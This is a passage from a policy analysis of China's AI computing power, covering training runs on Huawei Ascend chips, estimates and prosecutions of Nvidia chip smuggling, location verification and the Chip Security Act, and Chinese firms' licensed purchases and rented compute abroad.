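That is roughly three times the compute behind DeepSeek-V3 and ten times the limit in the strictest draft treaty.

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer that it was probably Huawei's 64 GB Ascend 910B or a similar chip. Assuming the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra, they estimate that the final run took about 33 days. Their range is 28 to 52 days, depending on whether the cluster made progress 75% or 40% of the time. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but it has not disclosed the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. The claim is technically plausible, but it rests on the company's word. LongCat scores well below the leading models in third-party tests.

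**China Telecom Xing 4.** The best-documented large run dates from November 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) identifies the model as Xing4.1-Preview and says China Telecom used no Nvidia chips. The cluster's rated performance equals that of about 6,200 H100s. At an MFU of 30%, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days and 10^25 in about two months. China Telecom has also released a 29-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Ascends and is training one with over a trillion parameters.

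Neither LongCat nor Xing 4 proves that China can train large models without foreign manufacturing, because many older Ascends contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. A large training run on the Ascend 950 would be better evidence.

### How long a frontier model would take

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate how long it would take to pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the 950DT. They assume that Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan, which puts the run at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would need roughly 49 days, or 33 to 146 depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of GB300s could finish in about five days.

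The final training run may account for a fifth or less of a model's development compute, since developers first test designs and train smaller versions. Developing the model would therefore take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. One laboratory could probably get that many only if Huawei or the government gave it priority.

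Poor utilisation is a serious obstacle to breaking a loose limit on training compute, but not a strict one. The central estimate implies that the chips would do useful work at only about 11% of their rated 8-bit speed, after allowing for time lost to failures. At that rate, about 1,000 Ascend 950s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and a cluster that small would probably run more efficiently. Reaching 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the loosest proposals, in the same time would take about a million chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total Ascend 950 production this year.

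### Does scarcity improve Huawei's software?

Epoch AI argues that Huawei's software could improve as Nvidia's CUDA did. CUDA improved partly because leading AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and exposed problems, which Nvidia then fixed in its software or its next design. Chinese laboratories have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei because they are short of compute, and export controls lead them to do more of their work on its chips. They also tend to publish their models, which may make them more willing than American companies to share technical details with their chip supplier.

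Chinese developers are already doing some of this. DeepSeek spent months rewriting parts of V4's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). Baptista reports that it also gave Huawei early access to the model and withheld it from American chipmakers. In December 2026 the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its new M4 model. Chi and Xu (2026) write in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the company responded by redesigning its models and its use of hardware together. AI may also help, since the Shenzhen engineers built an AI agent that rewrites slow Ascend programs, a job that has few human specialists.

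However, much of the joint work has concerned inference. When Huawei's engineers presented their adaptation of CANN to V4, they described improvements in running the model, and the South China Morning Post noted that cutting-edge Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. By mid-2025, ByteDance and Tencent had said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. These choices show that Nvidia's chips remain better for training, though Huawei's may still be usable. They also suggest that the incentive to improve CANN weakens whenever Chinese laboratories can get more Nvidia chips.

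TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that the company will use Ascends to train its next main model. If DeepSeek completes V5's pre-training on them, that will be stronger evidence than LongCat or Xing 4 that Chinese chips can train large models, because V5 is meant to compete with the best Chinese models and DeepSeek has reportedly failed to pre-train a model on Ascends before.

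## Chip smuggling: routes, quantities and enforcement

Some Chinese laboratories buy Nvidia chips from smugglers when they cannot buy them legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on allegations in two large cases and on an assumption about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. New American rules should slow the smuggling, but they will do much less to help find the chips already in China.

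These figures cover complete chips and servers that people physically moved into the country. They leave out smuggled memory, the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Most known schemes begin with a sale that looks legal. A front company, often using the name of an ordinary business, orders servers from an American supplier with paperwork that lists a permitted country as the destination. An intermediary in a transit country then sends the servers to mainland China or Hong Kong, where brokers sell them to the companies that will use them. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this route in four federal prosecutions.

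Suppliers and officials mostly check the first buyer, but diversion happens later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, who says the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

The Chinese end of the trade is fairly open, because selling chips that American law restricts is not illegal in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on online marketplaces, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Public institutions also buy restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found that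 Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts.

### The main cases

**Supermicro.** In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Supermicro, one of them a senior vice-president and board member. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the three allegedly caused the sale of at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to a firm that prosecutors call Company-1. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the firm as a Southeast Asian front. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, the servers went to Supermicro's plants in Taiwan, and the conspirators then had them repacked in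 unmarked boxes and sent to China with false shipping documents.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors explicitly trace only about $510 million of servers to China, all from late April to mid-May 2025. But they also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and that most of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. At Epoch AI's conversion rate for this case, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100e, so one network would have moved that much computing power in roughly three weeks. Supermicro told Fortune (2026) that it is not a defendant. One of the three accused was a fugitive when the charges became public.

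Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, or Nvidia's count may have missed them.

The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges. Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations about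 server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) adds that investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through a senior Commerce official, and that the department has not said who ordered this. The joint statement, issued a week later, promised to correct inaccurate reporting. House Democrats have asked for the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

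**Taiwan.** In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people with illegally selling 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the accused include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom prosecutors consider the central figure. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If each server held the usual eight chips, the total would be about 1,040. Epoch AI's smuggling figures, which are based on 8-bit speed, imply 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, so the shipment would equal roughly 2,600 H100e. The case is small, but it suggests that a supplier's compliance checks can fail when its staff are involved.

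**California.** On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of sending servers to China through third countries with false paperwork (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The FBI alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government, whereas the buyers in most other cases appear to be brokers and companies.

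Convictions cover much smaller quantities. In October 2025 Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Department of Justice says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

Some other prosecutions also concern attempted smuggling. In one, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained a restricted chip, for about $170 million in October 2023. An order's value can therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power China gained.

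By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. Of the eleven people charged in the four cases that Faisal reviewed, two had pleaded guilty by the end of November. Faisal's total of $974 million for those cases appears to count $510 million for Supermicro, and would be about three times as large if it counted the full $2.5 billion.

### What Epoch AI counted

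Epoch AI estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways, one starting from chips that went missing outside China and the other from chips on sale inside China. For the first estimate, it compiled a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
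| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press reports and an open criminal investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| All others | about 27,000 | about 27,000 | Mixture of court cases and press interviews |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power, partly because Epoch AI assumes that many of their chips were Nvidia's powerful B200s. The chips covered by the Hao Global plea account for less than 1%.

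Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It also reduces the whole database by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. With the midpoint of each range, the amount that really reached China in the known cases would be

*R* = (0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

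The 30,000 is the rest of the database. To include smuggling that nobody has discovered, Epoch AI in effect divides by the detection rate *d*, the share of all smuggling that shows up in known cases:

*S* = *R* ÷ *d*

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 612,000 |
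| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |

Lowering the detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight. The last column comes close to Epoch AI's own simulation, which gives a median of 530,000 for this method and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that interval's width therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, for which there is hardly any direct evidence.

Epoch AI's page gives two versions of the rate. The main text has a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note has a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%. The note probably reflects the actual model, because 24.5% is the midpoint between 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale (√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245). The choice hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but using an upper limit of 60% rather than 80% raises the smallest plausible total by a third.

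The median is based on detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers more similar to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can use records to reconstruct earlier shipments that they were too late to stop.

Two huge schemes account for most of the known smuggling. If the known cases represent a quarter of the total, the undiscovered part is three times as large and must include either several more schemes of that size or a great many small ones. This makes it difficult to apply one detection rate to every case, because large schemes involve more people and bigger payments and are probably easier to notice. If so, the true detection rate by volume is higher than the rate for a typical smuggler, and the estimate of total smuggling is too high. But long delays between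 investigations and public charges mean that some large cases from 2025 may not have surfaced yet.

The estimate also depends on whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. At a detection rate of 25%, the total is about 430,000 H100e if none did and 790,000 if all did. Proof that the chips were in a Malaysian warehouse all along would therefore lower the estimate considerably. A new case like the one in California would not necessarily raise it, because the model already assumes that most smuggling is undiscovered.

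### The resale market and the combined figure

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It then allows for buyers who arrange their own smuggling and never deal with a vendor, by assuming that about 82% of chips pass through the visible market. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

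75 vendors × 1,600 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

Epoch AI's final figure for 2024 is 169,000. The model allows for the possibility that a few very large dealers push the total well above what typical values suggest. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single company.

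This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It doesn't require guessing a detection rate for smugglers, but it does require a similar guess about the market, and the evidence comes from sellers who have reasons to exaggerate. The two methods are also not fully independent, because some small cases appear in both and the chips the Financial Times found on sale may include some that Supermicro's staff allegedly diverted.

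Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging random draws from their distributions, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose that two estimates each gave equal chances to 200,000, 500,000 and 2 million. Each would have a median of 500,000, but the average of one draw from each would have a median of 1.1 million. The chance of a result as low as 200,000 would also fall from one in three to one in nine.

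Averaging therefore makes the combined estimate higher and more precise than the evidence justifies. Each method by itself allows totals below 290,000, the bottom of the combined interval. A cautious reader might use a central range of 500,000 to 700,000 and treat 200,000 as still possible.

Even the lower figures are large compared with Chinese production. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 480,000 H100s in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Most of the growth came from more powerful chips, since the number of chips rose by only about two thirds.

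### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the Malaysian trade data

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work to produce one for 2025.

| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
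| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e in both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals differ from the sums of the annual figures because medians do not add up exactly. All these figures come from Epoch AI's comparison. The Epoch AI and CNAS estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100e because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of newer models. It assumes that 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% for CNAS, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

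The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them rely on the third. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its range for sales per vendor from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. For example, several sellers could have advertised the same chips, or chips they only hoped to obtain. The think tank's announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), gives a range of 10,000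 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024.

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on vendors or indictments. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, because exporting smuggled servers breaks the rules but importing them into China is legal, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

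The $3.2 billion gap corresponds to about 180,000 H100e at the price implied by the Supermicro case. Smuggled chips often sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the customs values include that markup, the figure falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. Malaysia alone could therefore account for a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate.

Some of the gap may have innocent causes. Countries often record the same trade differently, such as when goods pass through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. The data also overlap with the known cases, since Megaspeed's missing chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. Still, the data make a total of only a few tens of thousands of H100e hard to believe, though they do not help much in choosing between 300,000 and 1.6 million.

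Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, which left out shipments with vague descriptions. Investigators who rely on public documents will therefore miss nearly all of the smuggling, even when aggregate statistics show signs of it.

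### Slowing new shipments

American enforcement has so far been much slower than the smugglers. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and more than two years later no charges had been announced. In the Supermicro case, the department put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before prosecutors made their allegations public. The alleged network could move $510 million worth of servers in three weeks.

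Limited funding is part of the enforcement problem. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips in recent cases with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices the trade. More investigators could inspect more buyers, but the Megaspeed dispute suggests that political backing matters too. The government has charged 17 defendants and says that penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, but neither figure measures the share of smuggling it has stopped.

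Informants could make up for some of the missing staff. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate unanimously and went to the House (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). Rewards should work best against the schemes that move the most chips, because large schemes need many participants, any of whom could report them. Suppliers can also do more. Nvidia set up an export-control committee in November 2026 and put its trade compliance team under it (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*).

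The November licence requirement for five likely transit countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, gives officials a chance to examine a buyer before the chips leave, instead of trying to trace them afterwards, a common weakness in these cases. If the rule had existed in 2023, Megaspeed would have needed licences for its imports. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

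Smugglers can respond by changing routes. India, which C4ADS identified as a transit country, is not among the five, and neither is Taiwan, where the Supermicro servers allegedly went before China. The exemption for companies with American headquarters may also cause problems. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had sold or leased advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The risk depends largely on how strictly officials determine where such companies are really based.

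Demand for smuggled chips is unlikely to disappear, because both legal alternatives have shrunk. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and the November rule restricts renting chips abroad. Companies that lose access to rented chips may offer smugglers higher prices, so better enforcement might encourage some of the additional smuggling it has to stop.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

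Officials would catch diversion sooner if chips could show where they are. The leading method is a response-time check, in which the chip answers a trusted server at a known place with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time *t* limits the distance *d* between chip and server:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The test does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. Satellite positioning would not work as well because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, the signals do not get through data-centre walls and are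 easy to fake.

A fast answer proves that the chip is close, but a slow one might mean that the chip is in China or just that the network is congested. A chip with no internet connection gives no answer at all. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University, therefore recommends combining the signals with physical inspections. It concludes that the system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings. It also recommends that one body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise there could be no one left to hold responsible when a front company disappears.

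Estimates of the cost of location verification differ because they include different things. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of a full system feasible but non-trivial. Even a cost many times the IAPS estimate would be small compared with the value of the chips in a single large smuggling case.

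In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track chips (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

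The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals of this kind, audits at the buyer's site and certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips. These mechanisms differ greatly in strength. A certificate depends on the honesty of the company that signs it, which is what failed in the alleged schemes.

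The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, Legis1 reports. The bill was not yet law as of 4 December 2026, but it is one of three export-control measures that Congress may add to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the verification requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. The committee's version also calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the department used the full year, chips could leave without verification until December 2027. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would move nearly half a million more H100e in that time.

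### Finding the chips already in China

None of these measures would recover a chip that has reached a Chinese data centre. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which makes them less convenient to run but does not disable them. An update might add location checks to chips already sold, but a buyer in China has no reason to install it.

Enforcement can still produce a better count of smuggled chips. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, comparing imports with the equipment on site gave a specific number of missing chips. Court cases provide similar figures for past shipments, and a location system would add a list of chips that never respond. Because that list would also include broken and disconnected chips, inspectors would get only a rough idea of how many smuggled chips to look for, and they would still not know where to look.

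That uncertainty is tolerable if the goal is to deny China chips. The United States mainly needs to know whether smuggling is large enough to change China's position, and slowing next year's shipments matters more than locating last year's because newer chips are so much more powerful. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for verifying limits on AI training, because about 120 H100s could reach the strictest proposed limit in 100 days, and an ordinary gray-market order is 200 to 300.

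The Chinese government is much better placed than the US government to find these chips. Chinese customs recorded billions of dollars' worth of server imports that do not appear in Malaysian records, and Chinese buyers and brokers have no need to destroy their contracts because the resale is legal in China. If China joined an agreement and wanted to comply, it could probably trace and declare many of the smuggled chips. But if it wanted to keep some hidden, foreign inspectors would have only incomplete lists to use in challenging its declaration.

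## Licensed imports, rented compute and China's total

Chinese companies have legally bought about as much Nvidia computing power as smugglers have brought in, and they may rent more than that in data centres abroad. Both legal routes had narrowed by late 2026. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 after Beijing refused most of the chips that Washington allowed, and Washington had begun to require licences for large-scale renting. Counting all sources, China had access to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at home at the end of 2025, and perhaps another million abroad.

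### What happened to the H20 and H200

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips since 2020. Nearly half of that comes from 1.5 million H20s, whose H100e figure understates how useful they are for running finished models.

H20 sales barely recovered after Washington allowed them again in the summer of 2025. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

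Much the same happened to the stronger H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing decided case by case which ones to let in. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips, and that Hong Kong, where most of the licensed chips had to stay, cannot supply the power to run them.

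*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November. Two people cited in the article said about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

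The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that many would cost $18 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips in earlier quarters or the stockpile is smaller than the two sources believe.

Chinese companies still want the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that by late October a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times as high as a year earlier. A university's October tender listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000.

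### Nvidia chips outside China

Chinese companies have rented much better chips than they could import. In a typical arrangement, a cloud company buys Nvidia servers and installs them in, say, Malaysia. The Chinese customer uploads its code and data, runs the job and downloads the result, so no chip enters China. The US Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity in this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the same chips, which gave Chinese companies a reason to rent them instead.

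The known arrangements are large:

- **Oracle and ByteDance.** SemiAnalysis describes ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. A forecast from the first half of 2026 expected their largest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer. That is at least 625,000 H100e, or more than two thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year.
- **Aolani and ByteDance.** Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, gets business from ByteDance and was seeking a $480 million loan.
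- **Speedmatrix and Alibaba.** Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Speedmatrix is related to Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling investigation.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures cover all data centres, not just those with AI chips. About two thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is in Southeast Asia.

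Chinese developers can probably use chips abroad for large training runs, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, not with the customer, so a cluster in Johor can train a model about as well for a Beijing company as for a local one. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader noted in reply to the article. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that the leading Chinese models trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks some of that training may have taken place abroad.

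### What the November rule covers

The November 2026 rule ended the general freedom to rent compute by requiring a licence, and officials will review applications case by case. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

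The licence requirement starts at about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when an owner bought the chips for another purpose and later offers them to Chinese customers. It applies to American owners too, because the exemption for American companies belongs to the separate requirement for exports to Malaysia and four other countries (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Oracle can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it should need one to keep serving ByteDance on a large scale.

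The rule still leaves room for Chinese customers:

- **Small clusters.** On the same assumptions as for the proposed treaties, 760 H100s could perform about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is over six times the strictest proposed limit and about twice what DeepSeek-V3 needed. A company could also rent a cluster of this size from each of several unconnected providers.
- **Data centres in the United States.** Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has few tools to control who rents them, and a rule about exports probably does not change that.
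- **Recommendation systems.** The exemption for systems that recommend products or videos could cover a good deal of ByteDance's work. The same chips can also train language models, so officials would have to find out what a cluster is actually computing.

The rule has nevertheless had quick effects. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese companies, faced delays or extra reviews within a week. The largest loan, $6.6 billion, was for Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian customers include ByteDance. No lender had cancelled a deal. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialise.

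The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. At the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case, about $17,600 per H100e, that revenue would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e. Some of those chips would have served customers outside China, and Nvidia expects other buyers to take them. But the forecast suggests renting was about to become China's main source of additional computing power.

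### Why rented chips are easier to cut off and monitor

A company that rents a chip depends on the owner, who can close the account, disconnect the network or switch off the power, while a company that has the chip in its own building can use it without anyone's permission. Governments can put pressure on a rented chip's owner, data centre, lender and host country, but Washington has no comparable way to reach a smuggled server in Shenzhen. In late November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry promptly had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host or serve them.

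American companies also own most of the chips available to rent. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Customers can download a trained model and run it elsewhere, so cutting off their access does not undo finished training. Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 GB300s can train a model like Kimi K3 in about five days. At that rate, a well-supplied customer could finish several large runs before the deadline.

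Renting also leaves records. The chips' owner knows how many a customer uses and for how long, and can measure their power use and network traffic. These records don't directly reveal what the customer is training, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through an intermediary. But inspectors still have a location, a contract and an owner to question. Under an AI agreement, they could count the chips in the host country instead of searching for them in China.

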